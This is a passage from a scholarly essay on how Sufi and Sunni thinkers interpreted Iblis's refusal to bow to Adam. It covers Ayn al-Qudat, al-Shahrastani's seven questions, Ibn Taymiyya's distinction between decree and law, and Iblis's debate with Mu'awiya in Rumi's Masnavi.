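Elmi and Lumbard agree that Iblis is a monotheist and a lover in these passages, and that they belong with Ahmad al-Ghazali's teaching about love, but the two scholars differ in how much they build on them. Lumbard discusses the subject briefly at the start of a chapter on the history of love in Sufism. He spends far more effort separating al-Ghazali's authentic works from those falsely attributed to him, and the facts of his life from the stories about him.

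Elmi devotes a whole article to Iblis and makes larger claims. He says that Ahmad al-Ghazali created "a new transformative theology of Satan", though he acknowledges that this theology drew heavily on al-Hallaj. He even calls Iblis a Muslim in the literal sense, one who submits to God. Elmi does not cite Lumbard, and he lists as authentic a treatise on Sufi music that Lumbard shows was written by someone else, since its author mentions a book by the later poet Attar. None of Elmi's evidence about Iblis depends on that treatise. A more serious problem is that he often moves from what Ahmad al-Ghazali said to what Ritter or Ormsby says about Sufis in general, which makes the theology look more complete than the quotations show it to be.

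Elmi calls the sympathy for Iblis "a logical outcome" of the theory of love. This is partly true, especially of the sympathy for his patience under punishment, but the theory also gives reasons to criticize him. Pourjavady summarizes the lover's task as ceasing to be a separate self, yet Iblis insists to Moses on what he has done and how much better he has done it. By the standard of the *Sawanih*, he is still in the state of separation that al-Ghazali calls duality, which is hard to reconcile with his role as a teacher of tawhid.

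Wilkinson asks what love can mean once the difference between the lovers has disappeared. The question is especially awkward for Iblis, because his whole case depends on treating God, himself and Adam as separate. If everything comes from love and returns to it, Adam can't be simply "another".

Ahmad al-Ghazali praised Iblis for refusing to look at Adam, yet he himself became notorious for gazing at beautiful young faces as a spiritual exercise. According to Pourjavady, he believed that all created beauty flows from God's beauty, so that to adore something beautiful is to take part in a divine act of love. The first biographical stories about the practice come from Shams-i Tabrizi, who lived about a century later. Lumbard finds the best-known one highly stylized, but he too explains the practice as a way of witnessing God's beauty in human form. In this respect al-Ghazali would have had more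 in common with Moses, who looked at the mountain, than with Iblis.

### Why a perfect lover did not obey

Elmi ends his article by asking why Iblis, if he was a true lover, did not simply do as God asked. He doesn't answer the question. It is especially hard for him because he has already defined the lover as someone who "accepts without questioning" and surrenders completely to the beloved's will, a definition that fits the angels who bowed better than it fits Iblis.

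Jealousy is one possible answer. A lover devoted to one person cannot bear to turn to anyone else, even when the beloved asks. This is psychologically believable, but it means that Iblis cared more about keeping his devotion undivided than about what God wanted. Suppose a man asks a devoted friend to look after his child, and the friend refuses because he cares only for the man. The friend may be sincere, but most people would think he had misunderstood what friendship requires.

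Elmi also says that Iblis put God's first command, to worship Him alone, above the second command to bow. Al-Hallaj's Iblis makes that argument in the dialogue Baqli preserved, but in the scene Elmi quotes from Ahmad al-Ghazali, Iblis says only that he has never turned to another. His past devotion is a weaker excuse than an earlier command, because God never said that devotion could override a command.

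The archer suggests another answer. If Iblis had bowed, he would have been one angel among many, but God singled him out because he refused. Elmi, following Ritter, writes that Iblis wanted the curse because it set him apart from every other creature. This would explain why he refused, as well as what came after. But it also brings back the motive that the defence of Iblis was supposed to replace, because disobeying in order to stand out is close to saying "I am better than him".

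The remaining answer is that God did not really want Iblis to bow, and that Iblis followed God's will (*irada*) rather than His command (*amr*). Elmi attributes this answer to Ahmad al-Ghazali's Iblis too. It is the only answer on which Iblis could have been a perfect lover, since he would have done exactly what the beloved wanted. But he would have needed some way of knowing what God wanted other than God's command.

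## Did God will what He commanded? Ayn al-Qudat, al-Shahrastani and their critics

Theologians had argued for centuries about whether God wills everything He commands. Some used Iblis's refusal as evidence, though not to defend him. Ayn al-Qudat, a pupil of Ahmad al-Ghazali, used their distinction between God's will and His command to defend Iblis, arguing that God ordered him to bow without wanting him to, and that Iblis knew this.

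### Where the schools stood

A command (*amr*) tells a creature what to do, while God's will (*irada*) is what He decides will happen. *Ehl-i Sünnet ve Mu'tezile Kelâmı Açısından Emir ve İrade İlişkisinin Neliği Tartışması* (Bal 2024) compares how the main schools related the two. For the Mu'tazila, God's will for His creatures is the same as His command, His approval and His love. He wants people to believe and pray, so He tells them to, and He neither wants nor orders unbelief. When someone disobeys, God wanted the commanded act and the person did not, so the person is responsible. On this view, God wanted Iblis to bow.

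The Ash'aris and most other Sunni theologians thought this made God too weak. Abu Hamid al-Ghazali, Ahmad's brother, objected that, since people sin more often than they obey, the Mu'tazili view meant that most of what happens in the world follows the wishes of God's enemy Iblis. He said no village headman would put up with being in that position. The Mu'tazila could reply that God can force everyone to obey but wants people to obey by choice.

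The Ash'aris held that God wills everything that happens, including the evil He forbids. One argument on their side came from Qur'an 10:99, where God tells Muhammad that everyone on earth would have believed if He had willed it. Al-Nasafi (d. 1115), from the Maturidi school of Sunni theology, pointed out that if "willed" meant "commanded" here, God's command would have made everyone believe. God did command belief, and most people do not believe. Fakhr al-Din al-Razi argued from Abu Jahl and Abu Lahab, two of Muhammad's enemies in Mecca. God knew that they would never believe, and what God knows cannot turn out false. Their belief was therefore impossible, and since nobody wills the impossible, God commanded them to believe without willing it.

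Al-Razi's argument works only if "will" means a decision. Nobody decides to bring about something he knows will not happen, but people often want such things, as a mother may want her son at a wedding she knows he will miss. The Mu'tazila were talking about what God wants and the Ash'aris about what He decides, so much of the dispute is over the meaning of "will". They still disagreed about whether a creature can do anything that God has not decided on.

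Abu Hamid al-Ghazali used Iblis as an example, arguing that because God told him to bow and he did not, God cannot have willed him to bow. That conclusion is half of what the Sufi defence of Iblis needs. But Abu Hamid inferred it from the refusal, so Iblis could not have reasoned the same way while he was still deciding whether to bow.

An obvious problem with the Ash'ari view is that God orders Iblis to bow, decides that he will not, and then punishes him. Al-Ash'ari (d. about 935), who founded the school, seems to have accepted this. According to *John Hare's God's Command, 6.2.2., "Al-Ash'ari"*, a summary of the philosopher's work on the website Moral Apologetics, al-Ash'ari agreed that God charges unbelievers with a duty to believe, but did not infer that God gives them the power to do so. Hare distinguishes precepts, which a creature can break, from directly effective commands, such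 as God's "Be!", which bring about whatever He orders. The order to bow was evidently a precept.

According to Bal, al-Sabuni (d. 1184), another Maturidi, held that God commands the obedient so that they will obey, and commands those He knows will refuse to expose their opposition and leave them without an excuse. His example is Pharaoh, but the explanation also fits Iblis, since in several of al-Tabari's reports only God knew about Iblis's pride before the order.

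### A master who hopes for disobedience

Theologians told a story about a master and his slave to show that someone can give a real order and hope that nobody obeys it. In al-Razi's version, the master only wants to test the slave. In Abu Hamid al-Ghazali's fuller version, a ruler threatens a man for beating his slave. The man says that the slave never obeys him, and to prove it he orders the slave, in front of the ruler, to saddle an animal. He hopes that the slave will refuse, because his own life depends on it. But the order must be real, since otherwise the slave would not be disobeying by ignoring it.

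The Mu'tazilis answered that the master utters the words of a command without commanding anything. This is hard to accept from the slave's side, because he has heard an order from someone with the authority to give it and can't see into his master's mind. Bal also gives an office example in which a deputy passes on the director's order to an employee while hoping it will be ignored, but few employees would risk their jobs on a guess about what the deputy hoped.

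If the slave loves his master and has heard the ruler's threat, he should probably leave the animal unsaddled. The Sufi defence puts Iblis in this position. But Iblis has heard nothing comparable to the threat, and God curses him, whereas the master will be grateful to the slave once the ruler has gone. A slave who refuses out of loyalty is also not disobedient, so his refusal would save his master by deceiving the ruler. The theologians wanted to show only that an order and a wish can differ, not what the slave should do.

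If command and will are separate, every act belongs to one of four groups. On the Ash'ari view, the story of the bow fills them like this:

| | God willed it | God did not will it |
|---|---|---|
| God commanded it | The angels' bow | Iblis's bow, which never happened |
| God did not command it | Iblis's refusal | A refusal by the angels, which never happened |

The Mu'tazila would classify two of the entries differently. They held that God both commanded and willed Iblis's bow, even though it never happened, and that He neither commanded nor willed the refusal.

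On the Ash'ari view, God willed Iblis's refusal but did not command it, and the same is true of every other sin, including theft and murder. If God's will excused Iblis, it would excuse every sinner. Iblis's defenders therefore have to show something more, such as that God was pleased with the refusal, or that Iblis had a reason for it that thieves and murderers lack.

### Ayn al-Qudat and the guardian of the door

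Ayn al-Qudat (1097–1131) became chief judge of Hamadan, in western Iran, in his late teens. He wrote on theology and philosophy in Arabic and Persian, and Ahmad al-Ghazali chose him as his spiritual successor. The Seljuq government executed him when he was thirty-four.

Ayn al-Qudat wrote about Iblis at greater length than his teacher had, and he explained the refusal in several ways. In one passage, God openly orders Iblis to bow to Adam but secretly tells him to answer with the defiant question in 17:61, "Shall I bow to someone You made from clay?" In another passage, Iblis knows without being told that God does not want him to bow, and Ayn al-Qudat argues that someone who knows what his friend desires may go against what the friend tells him to do. God was testing who would bow to another because He said so. The angels all bowed, and only Iblis, their teacher, saw through the order. Elsewhere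 Iblis hardly has a choice, because love compels him and a lover has no will of his own. Ayn al-Qudat quotes a couplet about someone who throws a man into the sea with his hands tied and then warns him not to get wet.

These explanations conflict. If God gave Iblis a secret order, the refusal was obedience and belongs elsewhere in the table above. But the secret order also makes Iblis less perceptive and less remarkable as a lover, since anyone could have recited a line that God had given him. It also turns God's question in 7:12, about what kept him from bowing, into a pretence. The comparison with a friend restores his insight but does not explain how he got it. If love compelled him, he could no more help refusing than the man with his hands tied could help getting wet, so he deserves no credit for it.

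Ayn al-Qudat's general account of freedom is more careful than the couplet about the sea, because it leaves some room for blame. He thought that people cannot help choosing, as fire cannot help burning. On his view, a person must either write a letter or decide not to, and whichever he does comes from his own will.

In *Devil's Advocate*, Rustom argues that the defence of Iblis is more than the story of a tragic lover, and connects it with this theory of freedom and constraint and with Ayn al-Qudat's answer to the problem of evil. He adds that Ayn al-Qudat regarded philosophical and theological argument as a set of symbols for a higher way of being and knowing. If so, the different explanations of the refusal need not be consistent, because each may be a picture of what loving God is like. But this also limits the defence. A reader might learn about devotion from such a picture without finding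 in it any proof that Iblis was entitled to disobey, and even Rustom describes him as a fallen lover.

Ayn al-Qudat also made Iblis God's chamberlain, the official who controls access to a king, according to Bodman, who follows Peter Awn. The Muslim profession of faith begins "There is no god but God". Ayn al-Qudat treats "there is no god" as the realm of falsehood and "but God" as the presence of God. Iblis stands at the entrance to the second, where he tests the faith of those who try to reach God, and nobody enters without his permission. God wills both Iblis's testing of people and Muhammad's teaching of them.

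This fits the respite in the Qur'an rather well and suggests what God might gain from the refusal. But a reason for God to allow the refusal is not necessarily Iblis's reason for refusing. The comparison with a chamberlain also makes Iblis look better than he is in one respect. A good chamberlain is glad when a worthy visitor arrives, whereas Iblis in surah 7 hopes that God will find most people ungrateful.

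### Ibn Ghanim's dialogue

Ibn Ghanim al-Maqdisi, the preacher who copied from al-Hallaj's scene with Moses, has Iblis himself distinguish between God's command and His will. When Moses asks why he did not bow, Iblis replies that God had summoned him to proclaim one God alone. Moses says that Iblis abandoned God's command, but Iblis denies that God really commanded him. He calls the order to bow a command of trial, not of God's will, and says, "If it had been the command of His will, I would have bowed."

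On the Ash'ari view, whatever God wills happens, so any sinner can make Iblis's claim that he would have obeyed if God had willed it. A thief can say just as truthfully that he would have been honest if God had willed it. The claim counts in Iblis's favour, as a sign of loyalty, only if he means that he would have bowed gladly had he thought God wanted him to. That is difficult to believe of the Iblis in the Qur'an, who objects that Adam is made of clay and therefore beneath him. He would have had the same objection if God had wanted the bow.

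Ibn Ghanim's Iblis is less sure of himself than Ayn al-Qudat's. In Bodman's summary, God has been merciful to him and has given him a respite and a troop of followers. He wants more but receives the curse, and he ends in agony at the thought that he may never share in God's grace. Ayn al-Qudat's Iblis says he is ready for endless pain and asks for it as his due. Ibn Ghanim's portrait is more believable, but his Iblis's worry suggests that he doesn't really know whether he did what God wanted.

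### Seven questions for God

Al-Shahrastani (d. 1153), a theologian from north-eastern Iran, used Iblis to explain why people disagree about religion. His survey of religions and sects is partly available in English as *Muslim Sects and Divisions* (1984). In it, he promises to report each sect's views without favour or prejudice, then traces all their errors back to Iblis.

In a dialogue with the angels after his refusal, Iblis admits that God made everything, that God knows everything, and that nobody may question His power or will. He also admits that God is wise, but he has seven questions about that wisdom:

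1. God knew before He created Iblis what Iblis would do. Why did He create him?
2. God gains nothing from obedience and loses nothing by disobedience. Why did He command Iblis to know and obey Him?
3. Iblis did know and obey Him. Why did God then order him to bow to Adam, which would add nothing to his knowledge or obedience?
4. Why did God curse and expel him for not bowing, when the only wrong he did was to say that he would bow to God alone?
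5. Why did God let him back into paradise to deceive Adam, who would otherwise have stayed there for ever?
6. Why did God give him power over Adam's descendants, whom he can see and who cannot see him? Without a tempter they would have lived pure and obedient lives.
7. Why did God grant him respite? If God had destroyed him at once, there would have been no evil in the world.

God tells the angels to answer that Iblis's first admission was insincere. If he had truly accepted God as Lord of the universe, he would not have asked why. "I am not to be questioned as to what I do," God adds, echoing 21:23.

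This reply rejects the questions as a group without answering any of them. It is also somewhat unfair to Iblis, who has conceded God's power and asks only about His wisdom. In *Answering the Seven Cascading Contentions of Satan*, the twentieth-century Shi'i scholar al-Khorasani quotes al-Razi as saying that everyone who ever lived could not together find another answer. Al-Khorasani nevertheless tries to answer the questions one at a time.

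To the first question he replies that God's knowledge of what Iblis would do did not cause it. This is fair, but it does not explain why God still created him. Al-Khorasani himself argues that God wanted to test humanity, and that Iblis became the means of the test by his own choice. He also reports a philosophical answer, that Iblis displays God's name "the Deviator" and therefore has to reach the height of his own wickedness. That makes the wickedness look necessary, which is hard to reconcile with free choice. To the second question al-Khorasani replies that God imposes duties so that creatures can earn heaven or hell through their choices.

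He answers the third question, why God gave the order, more convincingly. He argues that God knew Iblis was proud and prescribed humility as a doctor prescribes medicine, and a patient who refuses his medicine can blame only himself. Iblis also assumes that he had already reached the limit of knowledge and obedience. Al-Khorasani compares him to Sufis who claim to have advanced beyond the need to pray or fast.

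The fourth question contains the most important plea in defence of Iblis. The plea leaves out his words in the Qur'an, "I am better than he", which al-Shahrastani quotes shortly afterwards. Al-Khorasani repeats the early commentators' reply that Adam was only a direction of prayer, and adds that paradise is no home for the disobedient. He also says that God cursed Iblis because Iblis blamed Him for the sin, which was worse than the sin itself. Surahs 7 and 15 do not support this explanation, since in both God expels Iblis before Iblis blames Him.

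Al-Khorasani replies to the fifth question that God neither forced Iblis to tempt Adam nor took away his freedom to do so. Adam's departure from paradise also allowed the prophets among his descendants to be born on earth.

The last two questions assume that people would not go wrong without a tempter. Iblis is the best evidence against this, because nobody tempted him. The angels in 2:30 also expected human beings to shed blood, and they did not mention a tempter.

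Al-Shahrastani says he found the dialogue in the Torah and in commentaries on the Gospels, but it is not in the Torah. Ibn Taymiyya later objected that it had no reliable chain of transmitters, and suspected that an opponent of predestination had invented it. His suspicion is reasonable, because the questions are most awkward for people who think God decided everything in advance.

Some of al-Shahrastani's contemporaries suspected him of sympathy with the Isma'ilis, a branch of Shi'i Islam. His English translators reject the charge and regard him as an Ash'ari. Gaiser (2008), in *Satan's Seven Specious Arguments*, concludes from more recent evidence that he was a Nizari Isma'ili, and compares his book with earlier Isma'ili works on sects. His affiliation affects how one reads the dialogue, because Isma'ilis believed that people need an imam to guide them. An Isma'ili author could have seen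 the refusal to bow to Adam as a refusal to follow the imam.

Al-Shahrastani's explanation of Iblis's refusal is one that a Sunni author could also have given. Al-Shahrastani says that Iblis preferred his own inclination to a clear command, and that people who rejected the prophets did the same when they asked whether a mere mortal would guide them. He also compares Iblis to the Kharijites, who broke with the caliph Ali in the seventh century because he let human arbitrators try to settle a civil war. He sees no difference between their slogan, that judgment belongs to God alone, and Iblis's statement that he bows only to God.

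The comparison is good because in each case someone uses a true statement about God to reject something God has allowed or ordered. It also reveals a flaw in the monotheist plea even if Iblis was honest about his motives. Al-Shahrastani's larger scheme is less convincing. It explains little about either the sect that denied predestination or the sect that denied free will, because it so easily traces both to the same error.

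### What God decrees and what He legislates

Ibn Taymiyya (1263–1328), a scholar of the Hanbali law school based in Damascus, and his closest pupil, Ibn al-Qayyim (1292–1350), thought that the Mu'tazila and the Ash'aris had each mistaken one kind of divine will for the whole of God's will. God's creative will covers everything that happens, good or bad. His legislative will covers everything He asks for and loves, whether or not it happens. Bal finds the same division in the late Ottoman theologian Izmirli Ismail Hakki, who illustrates the creative will with Qur'an 16:40, where God says "Be" to a thing and it exists, and the legislative will with 16:90, where He commands justice and generosity, which people often fail to practise.

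Ibn Taymiyya sorted actions into the same four groups as the table, but he was more definite about what God thinks of them. Some Ash'aris had equated God's love with His will, which would mean that He loved Iblis's refusal, since it happened. Ibn Taymiyya held that God hated the refusal, even though He had decreed it, and loved the bow that Iblis withheld. Anyone who defends Iblis by claiming that his refusal pleased God has to reject this view.

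A creature learns what to do only from God's legislative will. According to a well-known report, the caliph Umar turned back from Syria because of a plague, and someone asked whether he was running from God's decree. He replied that he was running from God's decree to God's decree. Umar did not know in advance which decree applied to him, so he did what seemed right and left the outcome to God.

In a treatise on what it means to be God's servant, Ibn Taymiyya criticized Sufis who were so absorbed in God's control over everything that they stopped distinguishing obedience from sin. He pointed out that Iblis also knew of God's control. Iblis called God his Lord, asked Him for respite and swore by His might, but was still an unbeliever. For Ibn Taymiyya, knowing that God rules everything, as Iblis did, is only part of tawhid (monotheism). One must also worship God alone, which includes obeying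 His commands.

Someone once sent Ibn Taymiyya a poem in which a non-Muslim asks whether he is disobeying God if God willed his unbelief and he is only following that will. Ibn Taymiyya replied in verse that Iblis had raised this question long ago, and that nobody accepts such an excuse from a person who has injured him. This is a good test of whether people who make the excuse believe it, and a man who forgave every robber on these grounds would be consistent. But it does not prove that God is just to punish someone for what He decreed.

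Both scholars held that God acts for wise purposes, even where people cannot see them, and were not content to say that nobody may question Him. Ibn al-Qayyim listed some things the world would lack without Iblis, such as patience under temptation, the struggle against evil, and much of the repentance that God answers with forgiveness. These are sensible answers to the first, sixth and seventh questions. But they have the same weakness as Ayn al-Qudat's image of the chamberlain, because they explain what others gain from Iblis but not why he should suffer for it.

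The distinction between decree and law answers fairly well Ayn al-Qudat's comparison with a friend and Ibn Ghanim's dialogue, where Iblis appeals to God's will against His command. It helps less with the dialogue that Baqli attributed to al-Hallaj, where Iblis complains that God had forbidden him to worship anyone else and now tells him to bow to Adam. Both orders are part of God's law, so reconciling them still requires the commentators' argument that the bow was not worship.

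### What Iblis could have known

Friends sometimes ignore what they are told. A host running late may call to tell his guests to start without him, and guests who know him well may wait anyway. Ayn al-Qudat's comparison is sound as long as the guests are right about what the host wants.

It is hard to see how Iblis could have been sure he was right. He had served God for a long time, but so had the angels, who had just misjudged God's plan for Adam and heard that He knows what they do not. A secret order would have told him, but then he would have been following a command, not a hidden will. In the Qur'an he never mentions such an order, even when God asks him why he did not bow. In 6:148 idolaters plead that they would not have worshipped other gods if God had not willed it. God tells Muhammad to ask them whether they have any knowledge of this, and says they are only guessing.

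On the Ash'ari view, whatever happens is what God willed. So if Iblis had bowed, God would have willed the bow, and Iblis could have claimed just as confidently to have done God's will. Resolving to do whatever God has willed therefore gives no guidance, because any action would fulfil the resolution.

Even if Iblis had known God's decree in advance, he would not have had permission to refuse. According to Bal, al-Maturidi (d. 944), the founder of the Maturidi school, observed that God tells believers to pray for the prophets and take their side, although He has sometimes willed that the prophets lose. A believer who learned that a prophet was about to lose a battle would still be wrong to join the other army.

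The Qur'an does contain someone who acts on hidden knowledge of God's purposes. In surah 18, a servant of God whom tradition calls al-Khidr damages a boat and kills a boy, which horrifies Moses, and later explains what harm he was preventing. He says he did not do it of his own accord (18:82), which commentators have generally taken to mean that God had told him to. Iblis mentions no such instruction when God asks him to explain himself, and answers instead that he was made from fire and Adam from clay.

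## Ibn Arabi, Attar and Rumi on what Iblis failed to see in Adam

Some later Sufis thought that Iblis's real mistake was seeing only clay in Adam. If God had put something of Himself into Adam, then bowing to Adam did not mean turning away from God, and Iblis did not have to choose between obeying God and worshipping Him alone. Baqli had already made this argument against al-Hallaj's portrayal of Iblis. Ibn Arabi made it part of a general account of what a human being is. The Persian poets Attar and Rumi turned it into stories, though both also gave Iblis some eloquent lines.

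### The two hands

Ibn Arabi (1165–1240) was born in Murcia, in Muslim Spain, and spent his last years in Damascus. Ascione places him between the "sober" and the "intoxicated" Sufis and describes his work as an attempt to reconcile God's unity with the many separate things people experience. His *Fusus al-hikam* ("Bezels of Wisdom") has 27 chapters, each named after a prophet or sage, and the first is about Adam.

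According to Ibn Arabi, God made the world because He wished to see His names, attributes such as mercy, power and vengeance, displayed in something other than Himself, much as people who know their own faces still look in a mirror. Without Adam, the world was an unpolished mirror. Every other creature shows some of the names, but only Adam shows all of them. The angels praised God by the names they knew and did not realize that He had others. Ibn Arabi adds that when they predicted that Adam would cause strife, they were themselves quarrelling with God.

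In God's question to Iblis about the one "I created with My hands" (38:75), Ibn Arabi first takes the two hands to be the pairs of opposites by which God describes Himself, such as pleased and angry, beautiful and majestic, outward and hidden. He later takes them to be two forms that Adam unites, the form of the world and the form of God. Adam's body comes from the materials of the world, while his inner nature follows God's own form, as in the hadith about God's image. Iblis is only a part of the world and lacks this completeness. He compared fire with clay, which are both parts of the world, but Adam was important because he united all the parts and also reflected their maker.

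On Ibn Arabi's account, the order to bow agrees with tawhid because the honour is due to the names that God displays in Adam, just as someone who admires a face in a mirror is not admiring the glass. An angel who bows to Adam for the sake of those names is honouring God. By refusing, Iblis honoured God only as far as he already knew Him. Unlike the view that Adam was only a direction of prayer, this account also explains Iblis's envy, because Adam has something that Iblis lacks.

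An obvious objection is that everything reflects God to some extent, so the same argument would allow people to bow to a calf. Ibn Arabi accepted more of this than most Muslims could. In his chapter on Aaron, whose people worshipped a golden calf while Moses was away, he writes that a person with real knowledge sees God in everything that people worship. Ibn Taymiyya attacked him fiercely for it. Ibn Arabi still thought that idolaters wrongly confine God to one image and that prophets are right to forbid idolatry. A creature therefore cannot know where to bow just from seeing what reflects God, and still needs God's command to single out Adam.

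The argument is also better at explaining why the order was good than what Iblis should have noticed. Before Iblis refused, God had mentioned the spirit He would breathe into Adam but not the hands with which He made him, and Iblis could hardly have worked out the doctrine of the names from that. The angels had not worked it out either, and they bowed. Seeing God in Adam would have given Iblis a reason to bow gladly, but he did not need that reason to obey.

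Ascione reports the scholar William Chittick's argument that the goal of Ibn Arabi's philosophy is human perfection, not the "oneness of being" for which he is famous. If Chittick is right, the bow matters more to Ibn Arabi than the chapter's few lines on it suggest, because by refusing to bow, Iblis refuses to acknowledge why God made the world.

In his largest work, *The Meccan Openings*, Ibn Arabi retells a debate between Iblis and Sahl al-Tustari, a ninth-century Sufi who taught al-Hallaj. Iblis quotes God's statement that His mercy embraces all things (7:156) and points out that he is a thing. Sahl replies that the verse goes on to promise mercy to the God-fearing. Iblis answers that Sahl is limited and God is not, and Sahl has no reply. Ibn Arabi says that Iblis was Sahl's teacher on this point.

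### Attar's spy

Farid al-Din Attar (d. about 1221), a poet and pharmacist from Nishapur in north-eastern Iran, let Iblis see what the angels missed. In *The Conference of the Birds*, God is about to breathe the spirit into Adam and orders the angels to bow so that they will not watch. With their foreheads on the ground, they see nothing, but Iblis keeps his head up. He says he knows Adam is more than clay and that he would give his life to learn the secret. God tells him that a king who buries treasure kills anyone who saw where he put it. Iblis begs for respite and God grants it, but brands him a liar so that nobody will believe him. Iblis replies that he has seen the treasure and does not fear the curse, because it comes from God just as mercy does.

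Attar's story neatly explains the bow, the respite and Iblis's bad reputation. It also reverses Ibn Arabi's account, in which Iblis fails to recognize what Adam is. But it leaves Iblis with less of an excuse for refusing than he has in al-Hallaj. Because he knows that God has hidden something of Himself in Adam, he can't plead that Adam is merely "another", and he has more reason to bow than the angels do. His fault is closer to curiosity than to contempt, since he wanted the secret more than he wanted to obey.

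Bodman, following Peter Awn, says that Attar's Iblis was proud, but that even his pride served his desire to know God's essence. Iblis keeps hoping for mercy. He might deserve a reward at the Judgment because he has served God's plan, and God alone can decide whether to restore him. He is also the first to say "I", in "I am better than him", and he warns others against it. In another story in *The Conference of the Birds*, God sends Moses to Iblis for advice, and Iblis tells him never to say "I", or he will become like Iblis. Al-Hallaj had identified the same fault, but in his book the narrator points it out. Attar's version is rather more hopeful because Iblis has understood the fault himself.

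Attar also passed on a much nastier story in his collection of saints' lives. Iblis leaves his small son, al-Khannas, with Eve. Adam comes home, cuts the child up and hangs the pieces from a tree, but Iblis puts him back together. The next time, Adam burns the boy and scatters the ashes, and Iblis revives him. The third time, Adam fries him, and he and Eve eat him. This delights Iblis, who had wanted a way into the human breast all along. Bodman uses the story to show that for many Sufis Iblis was less an outside enemy than a part of the soul. This raises the question of how much responsibility for a sin belongs to Iblis and how much to the sinner, which Rumi has Iblis debate.

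### Iblis wakes the caliph

Jalal al-Din Rumi (1207–1273) was a preacher and religious scholar in Konya, in what is now Turkey. According to Ascione, he differed from the other Sufis she studies by contemplating God through his companionship with one man, Shams-i Tabrizi. Rumi therefore had a personal interest in whether one can see God in another human being. His longest work, the *Masnavi*, is a Persian poem in six books. He constantly interrupts its stories with other stories and speaks both for and against his characters.

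In the second book, Mu'awiya, the caliph who founded the Umayyad dynasty, is asleep in his palace, with the door locked because he is tired of visitors. Someone wakes him and hides behind a curtain. When Mu'awiya asks who is there, the intruder admits that he is Iblis. He says the time for prayer is nearly over and Mu'awiya must run to the mosque, and he quotes Muhammad on the importance of being on time. Mu'awiya says this is like finding a burglar in the house who claims to be keeping watch.

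Iblis defends himself by describing his old love for God. He says that he was once an angel, and that nobody forgets a first love, just as a traveller does not stop loving his own country. God rocked his cradle and fed him milk. He compares God's kindness to a coin in which anger is only a speck of alloy, and says God sends His lovers away to teach them the value of being near Him. If envy made him refuse to bow, he argues, that envy came from love, because every lover fears that someone else will sit beside the beloved. He says there was only one move on the board and God told him to play. He played it and lost, and even now he enjoys having lost to God.

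This Iblis says nothing about worshipping God alone. He is closer to the jealous lover Elmi found in Ahmad al-Ghazali, and more honest than al-Hallaj's Iblis, since he calls his motive envy. But the board game undermines his confession, because if he had only one move, his love and envy made no difference to what he did. The angels played on the same board but made a different move. He also says that he ignores the "cause" everyone else discusses and looks only at God's eternal mercy. The usual English translation explains the cause as God's anger, but the Persian could equally mean whatever made God angry. In that case, Iblis is declining to think about his own refusal.

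Mu'awiya replies, "These things are true, but your share in these things is wanting." He lists the people Iblis has ruined, from the people of Noah to Pharaoh and Muhammad's enemy Abu Jahl. He compares Iblis's learning to a fowler's whistle, which imitates a bird to lure birds into the net. Bodman finds this reply rather flat beside Iblis's speech. It is flat as poetry, but it is a good argument. A whistle has to be accurate to work, so we can't infer Iblis's motive from the beauty and truth of what he says about God.

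Iblis then changes his argument and compares himself to a touchstone, which shows whether a coin is gold but does not make it false. When nobody can tell whether a cub is a wolf or an antelope, one puts down bones and grass to see which it goes to, and Iblis says he puts down the bones. The prophets offer people devotions and he offers them lusts, but in his account both are testing them. He says he is not God and cannot turn a good man bad. He also compares himself to a mirror, which only a fool would burn because he dislikes his own face in it, and to a gardener who tends the fruitful trees and cuts down the dry ones.

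Rumi has Iblis tell a parable that undermines his own defence. A dry tree protests that it is innocent, and the gardener answers that its dryness is crime enough. The tree says that it is at least straight, and the gardener replies that it would have done better to be crooked and full of sap. Iblis means to defend the gardener, but he resembles the dry tree because he insists that he was upright. Adam is like the crooked tree with sap, since he did wrong but could still repent.

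Elsewhere in the poem, Rumi supports part of the claim about Iblis's job by having God supply the bait. In an English version on IntraText, Iblis asks God for a strong trap in which to catch human beings, and God gives him gold, silver and horses. Iblis keeps asking for more until God shows him the beauty of women, and then he snaps his fingers and dances. His delight suggests that he wants people to fail, which doesn't fit the comparison to a touchstone, a neutral test of whether a coin is false.

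Mu'awiya refuses to buy anything from such a merchant. He then turns to God and admits that he cannot beat Iblis in argument, since even Adam, whom God had taught the names, could not.

In his third speech, Iblis blames the sleeper and the lower soul. He says that people eat too many sweets, come out in boils and then curse him. They run at bait like a fox after a sheep's fat tail because desire blinds them to the snare. Iblis says he did one bad thing and has been sorry ever since, and now every man and woman blames him for their own sins.

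This has support in Qur'an 14:22, where Satan tells the damned that he had no power over them except to call them, and that they should blame themselves. Rumi, like most Sufi teachers, would have agreed that people use the devil as an excuse. But Iblis holds Mu'awiya to a standard he rejected for himself. He now blames human sin on human desires, though two speeches earlier he excused his own sin by saying that God had left him only one move.

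Mu'awiya again demands the truth, and Iblis asks how he would recognize it. Mu'awiya cites a saying of Muhammad that lies trouble the heart and truth calms it. He adds that this works only for a healthy heart, since Adam's greed for the forbidden wheat left him unable to taste the lie. He tells a story about a newly appointed judge who weeps because he must decide between two people who know the facts when he does not. His deputy reassures him that the litigants know the facts but have an interest in the outcome, while the judge can see because he has none. Mu'awiya says that he too has given up desire, and that he does not expect sugar from vinegar or kindness from Satan.

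This last step looks uncomfortably like Iblis judging Adam by what he was made of. But Mu'awiya has a long record of Iblis's actions to judge him by, while Iblis condemned Adam before Adam had done anything.

### The confession

Iblis finally confesses that he woke Mu'awiya for the congregational prayer because Mu'awiya would have wept at missing it, and his grief would have been worth two hundred prayers. Rumi inserts a story about a man who reaches the mosque as the others are leaving and sighs so bitterly that one of them offers him his own completed prayer in exchange for the sigh. That night a voice tells the buyer that he has bought the water of life. Iblis could not bear to let Mu'awiya have a sigh like that. "I am envious," he says, and he admits that deceit and malice are his work. Mu'awiya answers that Iblis has now told the truth. He calls Iblis a spider who should go and catch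 flies, and says Iblis called him to something good to keep him from something better.

Bodman thinks that this ending "pales in comparison" with the three speeches, and suspects that the speeches contain what Rumi most wanted to say. The confession is the expected one, but it does not affect the three speeches equally. It refutes the second, because a touchstone is impartial and Iblis has just tried to stop a man from doing too well. It also contradicts his claim in the third speech that he hates greed and enmity, though not what he says there about human desire.

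Iblis's confession is compatible with his first speech, in which he said that envy comes from love, for fear that another will become the beloved's companion. He wakes Mu'awiya for that reason, because grief would have brought Mu'awiya closer to God. Iblis can therefore still be a lover, but one who wants God to himself and tries to keep others from growing close to God.

It also shows that Iblis understands the value of regret. He says that he is sorry, and he has just explained that one heartfelt sigh over a missed act of worship is better than the act. Yet he never offers to bow, the act he himself missed, and he spends his time preventing other people from sighing over theirs.

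### Clay, analogy and blame

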